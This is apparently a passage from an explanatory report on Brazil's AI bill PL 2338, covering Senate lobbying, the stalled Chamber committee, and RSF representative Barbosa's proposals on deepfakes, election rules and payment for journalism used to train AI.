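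Lobbyists also failed to win some of their main demands. CNI and the technology companies wanted regulators to act only on the risks named in the law. Gomes kept the list open, so that regulators could add new high-risk uses, though he made them justify their decisions more fully. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund, he also rejected proposals from the development ministry, which had met CNI and wanted more legal certainty for investors. Amendments to let AI companies train models on online content without paying for it also failed.

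These defeats show that the companies did not control the bill, but they may still have had influence over its treatment of recommendation algorithms, where they faced much weaker opposition than on copyright. In the copyright debate, the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat had testified at the same hearing as Google, and Rodrigues read the committee a long list of famous musicians and actors who supported Gomes's report.

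Business groups did get other things they wanted. Gomes said he had considerably relaxed the rules on assessing AI systems out of respect for economic freedom. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who followed the negotiations, told Núcleo that CNI "really has significant influence on this project". When Gomes thanked the bill's supporters on 5 December, he named both CNI and Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

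The most likely explanation is a political trade. Zanatta said the talks dragged on because the government insisted on keeping information integrity in at least some parts of the bill. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee voted after the party blocs reached an agreement. Senator Chico Rodrigues, whose party supported the government, said that Lula's administration needed to deliver the bill. The government's side got the bill through the Senate with payment for authors and the words "information integrity" still in it. The opposition got Article 77 and the removal of the algorithms from the list.

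Lobbying may well have made the opposition's demands firmer, and Núcleo reports that it amplified senators' fears of censorship. But RSF's statement that the pressure "resulted in" the exclusion is stronger than the evidence. Proving it would require a company's draft of one of the three amendments, or an on-the-record account from a senator or lobbyist of how the amendment came about.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

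The Senate did not formally send the bill to the Chamber until 17 March 2025. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, gave it to a special committee and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Congresso em Foco noted that Ribeiro had handled a major tax reform. The committee, chaired by Luísa Canziani, has 33 full members and first met on 20 May.

The committee's schedule, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), set aside June to September for public hearings. Ribeiro would then write his report, and the committee would debate it and vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings by 30 September. Barbosa testified at the 10 September hearing, which several deputies had requested, including Orlando Silva, the former rapporteur of PL 2630.

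The hearings ended on time, but the report did not follow. On 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the Senate vote, 49 organisations, including Coalizão Direitos na Rede and RSF, wrote to the deputies. In the letter, which Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reproduces, they asked Ribeiro to release his text and to leave enough time to study any changes to the Senate's version. This was a sensible request, because in the Senate the decisive amendments were filed and accepted within a day.

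The signatories also complained about the hearings. The work plan had promised balanced panels, but they said the first hearing, on 10 June, had included only one woman and one representative of civil society, and no Black or Indigenous speakers. They asked for roughly equal numbers from each sector.

The letter covers wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, voice-cloning fraud, manipulated media in elections, and copyright, among other issues. It does not ask the deputies to put recommendation algorithms back on the high-risk list. The omission suggests that Barbosa's request was not the wider coalition's first priority at that point. It doesn't mean that RSF had dropped the idea, since a letter with 49 signatories has to concentrate on what they all agree about.

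The year ended without a vote, and on 9 June 2026 Motta ruled one out for that week too. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta told journalists Ribeiro had not finished, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. The last condition is awkward for Barbosa because, if the two houses agree on a text beforehand, senators can object to the return of the algorithms before any deputy has voted on it.

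The Social Communication Council, which Barbosa joined in 2023, held its own debate on the bill on 3 August 2026. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was still waiting for the special committee's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

By early December 2026 Ribeiro, the rapporteur, had published no report, and neither the special committee nor the full Chamber had voted on PL 2338. Critics have begun to question Ribeiro himself. Prado (2026) reported in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that Ribeiro had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and had argued for more flexible AI rules. He had also been rapporteur for a bill giving data centres tax breaks, which the government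 expected to cost 7.2 billion reais between 2026 and 2028.

Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the rapporteur of hollowing out the regulation of AI. Sleeping Giants had signed the open letter, so Ribeiro is not a neutral observer. The data-centre bill also came from the government, and a rapporteur on AI has good reason to visit AI companies. It will be much easier to judge whether he is weakening the bill when there is a draft to compare with the Senate's.

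The article was mainly about another proposal, known in Brazil as the "Big Techs bill", which is easy to confuse with PL 2338. That bill deals with competition in digital markets and would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the Chamber passed it in early December and sent it to the Senate. The vote shows that deputies are willing to regulate these companies on competition, which is different from regulating what people see in their feeds.

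Barbosa gave Ribeiro her requests in September 2025, and no published draft shows whether he has accepted any of them. The only official text before the deputies is still the one the Senate passed in 2024, which leaves the algorithms off the high-risk list and includes Article 77.

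## What does she ask for on deepfakes, elections and journalism?

Barbosa wants the AI law to make companies prevent harmful deepfakes and pay for the journalism they use. A deepfake is a synthetic or manipulated image, video or recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. These were her second and fifth recommendations to the deputies in September 2025. RSF had set out its view on payment two years earlier in a charter for journalists. On deepfakes, she asks legislators for much more than RSF asks of newsrooms in the charter.

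### From a charter to a law

RSF published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism on 10 November 2023 with 16 partner organisations. According to Congresso em Foco, which printed the full text in Portuguese, a commission of 32 people drew it up. Its ten principles are, in brief:

1. Journalistic ethics guide how newsrooms use technology.
2. People make the editorial decisions and can switch an AI system off at any time.
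3. AI systems for newsrooms go through an independent evaluation first.
4. Outlets answer for everything they publish.
5. They disclose any significant use of AI and keep a public register of their systems.
6. They trace where their material came from and how it has changed.
7. They keep authentic and synthetic material apart, and do not make realistic AI images of real people.
8. Their recommendation systems show a range of views, and readers can turn them off where possible.
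9. Journalists take part in the governance of AI.
10. AI companies credit their sources, pay fairly and keep a record of the journalism they use.

The charter is a code of ethics, so nobody can fine an outlet for breaking it. It is also written mainly for journalists. A scammer who fakes a newsreader's voice has not agreed to follow it, and the company whose software he uses probably hasn't either. The tenth principle contains demands for AI companies, but they can ignore them.

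Barbosa asks the deputies for rules that would bind those outsiders. Under the charter, newsrooms should not make deceptive images of real people, while she wants the law to stop anyone from making harmful ones. The charter's eighth principle covers an outlet's own recommendation system, and she wants rules for the feeds of Facebook or YouTube. Her position on payment matches the charter's, but a law could force companies to pay.

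### Which deepfakes, and who should stop them?

Barbosa objects only to some deepfakes. In a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados, she says that hundreds of fake videos of the deputy Nikolas Ferreira meeting the Pope might have little effect on public debate, and that a clip of Donald Trump dancing with Elon Musk would harm neither of them. She worries more about a fake of the US president commenting on a Brazilian election result, or saying that the president of the Supreme Court was packing his bags to flee the country.

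Her example from journalism was William Bonner, who presented *Jornal Nacional*, Brazil's best-known television news programme. During the 2024 local elections, a series of deepfakes exploited viewers' trust in him by showing him endorsing city council candidates.

She thinks deepfakes also lead people to distrust true reports. Once people know that a convincing video of Bonner may be fake, they have a reason to doubt the real ones. This is plausible, and a politician caught on tape has an incentive to call the recording a fake. But she gave the deputies no evidence that deepfakes had lowered trust in news. She also gave none for her claim that manipulated videos had affected voting in Argentina.

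To deal with this, she first wants AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable label, so that everyone knows what they are seeing. Viewers will see that label only if the app displays it, so her aim also requires a visible notice.

She also said that labels are not enough, because a deepfake can hurt someone even when everyone knows it is fake. For example, labeling a fake nude photograph of a teacher does not spare her the humiliation. Barbosa therefore wants AI providers to be required to "robustly" prevent harmful deepfakes of people who have not consented. People who create or spread such deepfakes would be liable, and those who publish them intentionally would face proportionate penalties.

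In her slides, Barbosa applies the penalty rule to deepfakes that cause harm *and* lack the person's consent, but in her speech she said "or". Under the spoken version, someone could face a penalty for posting the clip of Trump and Musk, which she had just called harmless, if the two had not agreed to it. The slide version fits her examples much better.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur, questioned blaming the technology. He said AI does not invent anything, because a person always gives the command. Barbosa agreed that users must answer for what they do, but said developers must too. For example, she said, a developer can build a system that will not produce sexual deepfakes of children.

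Brant, the digital policy secretary, had given a good reason for this earlier in the hearing. Social network companies don't necessarily know that a video is fake, whereas an AI system creates it at someone's request. He wanted some liability for AI systems that generate criminal deepfakes of public figures or brands, but warned that the deputies would have to be cautious.

Barbosa's example is an easy case, however, because a developer can refuse every sexual image of a child, whatever reason the user gives. A request for a video of Bonner endorsing a candidate is harder to handle, because the software cannot determine whether he agreed or whether the clip is for a comedy show. The developer could refuse all realistic videos of famous people, but that would block a lot of legitimate satire along with the false endorsements.

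### The government's working group

Brant's secretariat set up a working group on deepfakes in May 2025, with Barbosa among its 30 members. The group met every two weeks and soon focused on PL 2338. Its report, the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, cites events up to January 2026. The report does not necessarily reflect each member's opinion, so its proposals are not evidence of Barbosa's own views.

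The group found two large gaps in the Senate's text. First, the duty to label synthetic content is in Article 19, which is part of the section on high-risk systems. General-purpose image generators are not in that category, so the duty would not cover the programs that make most deepfakes. Second, the bill bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material only if that is their purpose. A company that sells an ordinary image generator could say that its product had a different purpose, even if users made such material with it every day.

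The report also cites a 2023 study by Security Hero, which found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornography and that 99 percent of the people targeted in that pornography were women. Barbosa's examples were mostly of politicians and journalists. A law that covered only those groups would miss most of the problem, but her general wording would also protect women targeted in pornography.

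Events soon after her testimony strengthened her case for a duty on providers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to "undress" women and girls in photographs. Punishing each user would have been slow, but the company could change what Grok produced. On 20 January 2026, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office recommended that X prevent these images. Brazilian authorities could therefore already ask a provider to prevent such harm, but Barbosa wants a law that requires providers to do so.

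The secretariat chose among the group's drafts, and its choices are narrower than her request in some respects.

| Subject | Senate's text | Secretariat's proposal | Barbosa's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | For high-risk systems | For general-purpose and generative AI, both visible and machine-readable | For AI-generated content, machine-readable |
| Sexual images of children | Bans systems made for this purpose | Bans systems that make such images possible | Providers must prevent them |
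| Sexual images of adults | No specific rule | The person shown must consent, and the user must identify themselves | Providers must prevent harmful images made without consent |
| Satire and parody | Artistic works may carry discreet labels | No need to state whether a public figure consented | No written exception |

At the September hearing, Brant had suggested banning intimate deepfakes made without consent. The group considered banning systems that make sexual deepfakes, but decided against it because some uses are legitimate, such as those by sex workers or the adult film industry. The secretariat added that providers that cannot verify consent should block sexual images of identifiable people. In practice, this comes close to what Barbosa wants, because verifying a stranger's consent is difficult.

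The secretariat was more careful about satire than Barbosa was. Its text would require the label on a realistic image of a person to state whether that person had consented, with an exception for satire, parody, criticism or humour about public figures. Someone who abused the exception could still be liable. Barbosa relies on the word "harmful" to protect jokes, which is risky because good political satire is often meant to harm a politician's reputation. She could add the secretariat's exception to her proposal without losing anything she asked for.

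Neither proposal specifies how much prevention is enough. The report describes online forums where people share tricks for getting round AI safeguards. If the law bans any system that makes a forbidden image possible, even a careful company could be in breach if one trick works. Barbosa's term "robustly" sets a looser standard, but a regulator would have to define it.

She placed her request under Article 13, which lists the systems banned as excessive-risk. It fits poorly there, because an image generator that can produce a false endorsement can also produce a birthday card. A separate duty to build and test safeguards would suit her purpose better than a ban on the system.

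### The 2026 elections

Even a quick vote in the Chamber might have come too late for the general election of October 2026. Under Brazil's one-year rule, a change that significantly affects an election must become law a year before it. The deadline was 4 October 2025, 24 days after Barbosa testified (Correio Braziliense, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*, 2025). The deputies might have argued that a general AI law does not change the electoral process, but a clause on political deepfakes would have made a challenge likely.

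The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which issues rules for each election, was therefore left to regulate the campaign. In 2024 it amended Resolution 23.610 of 2019, its general rules on election advertising, to ban deepfakes in campaign advertising and require clear notices when a campaign uses AI. It amended the resolution again on 2 March 2026 through Resolution 23.755, which is listed in Câmara dos Deputados' *Inteligência Artifical nas Eleições* (2026).

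The court can act faster than Congress, but several lawyers told Correio Braziliense that its powers are limited. Izabelle Lima, of the São Paulo bar association's electoral law committee, said it could not create a general legal framework for AI by resolution. Ulisses da Conceição, who chairs the bar's AI committee in the Federal District, thought it could require labels in campaign advertising and set up quick procedures to remove fraudulent content. He blamed Congress for leaving the court to deal with the problem.

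A ban on using deepfakes in a campaign also does little to help a candidate once a deepfake of them is circulating. The working group cites research on the 2024 local elections by IDP, a Brazilian law school, which found that sexual deepfakes of women candidates were very difficult to fight through the electoral courts. The researchers suggested that investigations may be too slow, and that victims may struggle to bring a case or fear what a complaint would do to their private lives and campaigns. This supports Barbosa's view that it is best to prevent software from making deepfakes in the first place.

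Deputies have also proposed election laws. A list the Câmara dos Deputados compiled in May 2026 includes a 2023 bill to add deepfakes to the elections statute. It also includes PL 450 of 2026, which would require labels on political content that algorithms generate *or amplify* during an election. The second bill touches on her concern about feeds, though only at election time.

Barbosa spoke about the coming election campaign on 11 December 2025, at a Senate hearing on violence against journalists. She said deepfakes were becoming realistic enough to deceive the public completely, which she called extremely worrying in an election (Senado Federal transcript). She added that people had used them around COP30, the UN climate conference Brazil had just hosted, to promote climate denial and discredit journalists who report on environmental crimes.

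She also told the senators that RSF had found more than 3 million posts stigmatising the press during three months of the previous presidential election. The figure measures hostility to journalists, not how common deepfakes were, but it helps explain why she treats fakes of newsreaders as part of a wider attack on the press. RSF planned to monitor the 2026 campaign with the Coalizão em Defesa do Jornalismo, an alliance of press organisations.

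### Paying for journalism

Barbosa's fifth recommendation was to keep the bill's rules on payment for protected works that companies use to train or develop AI systems (Article 65). Her slides divide the request into three rights: to know whether an AI system is using journalistic work, to authorise or refuse that use, and to be compensated for it. She said little about it in her speech because the previous speaker had already made the case.

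That speaker was Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of Fenaj, the national federation of journalists. He argued that generative AI only recombines what people have already made, so using journalists' work without permission, credit or payment is plagiarism. He wanted compulsory payment, full disclosure of training data and protection for jobs in journalism.

Santos said that Brazilian journalism lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, or 18 percent of the total. This shows that the industry was already weak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022. Paying newsrooms for the use of their work in AI training might help them survive, but it would not reverse a decline that had other causes.

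Barbosa made a better argument at the Senate hearing in December. News is expensive to produce in a country as large as Brazil, and AI companies scrape it to train their models without paying for it. She said that the media lacked financial stability in 160 of the 180 countries RSF monitors. An outlet short of money may give in to a mayor who controls the city's advertising, or to a company that buys it. On this view, payment protects the public's access to independent reporting as well as journalists' incomes.

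It could also create a new dependence. A newspaper that relies on money from an AI company may hesitate to investigate that company. Payment required by law is safer than a private deal in this respect, because the company can't simply cancel it after a critical story.

Sérgio Branco of ITS, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, raised the most serious practical objection. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law of the country where an author seeks protection applies. If a company trains its model abroad on a Brazilian reporter's articles, the reporter has to sue there, under that country's law. Some countries allow training without payment. If Brazil makes it expensive, Branco argued, companies will train elsewhere, Brazilian authors will receive nothing, and Brazil will not develop competitive systems of its own.

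Branco would let companies analyse text and data freely by default. They would pay when an author opts out or a work requires a licence, as with articles behind a paywall. Brant replied that companies could move training abroad under an opt-out system too. He added that copyright holders in the European Union, which has such a system, reported that it had not worked because the companies were so much more powerful. Brant is right that companies might still leave under Branco's model, but they have less reason to if most training is free.

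Branco wanted journalism to have some protection. Copyright does not cover facts, so an AI system can rewrite a news story without infringing copyright and still use the reporter's research. He thought the law should discourage uses that replace the original, and that competition law would have to provide part of the protection.

This matters more now that chatbots search the web while they answer. Diogo Cortiz, an AI researcher at the Catholic University of São Paulo, said a company can list the works it used in training, but cannot list in advance what its system will look up for each user. He said AI answers in search engines cut traffic to websites by 60 to 70 percent. Carla Egydio of Ajor, the association of digital news outlets, said about 40 percent of people don't click any link when a search engine gives them a summary. Neither named the research behind these figures.

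Barbosa's speech mentioned only the development and training of AI systems, but her slides cover both training and "use", so her request extends to these live answers. The slides' version is stronger and partly addresses Branco's point, because a company that trains its model in another country still has to deliver its answers to readers in Brazil, where a Brazilian law could more easily require payment.

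The Senate's text does not clearly do this. The presentation *Impactos na Comunicação Social da IA Gen* lists it among the concerns speakers raised at the Chamber's hearings, along with the risk that authors would earn nothing from training done abroad. Another concern was that the money might never reach the people who do the work, because the rights-holder is often a publisher. The government has proposed to Ribeiro that individual authors should have a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer. This would bring the bill closer to the Paris Charter, which says outlets should pass a fair share on to their journalists.

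Ribeiro feared that AI companies would license content only from the biggest outlets and leave out the small ones. Egydio proposed collective bargaining as a solution, since a local news site by itself has little chance of getting a fair price from a company like Google. In December, Barbosa said that non-commercial outlets should receive compensation too.
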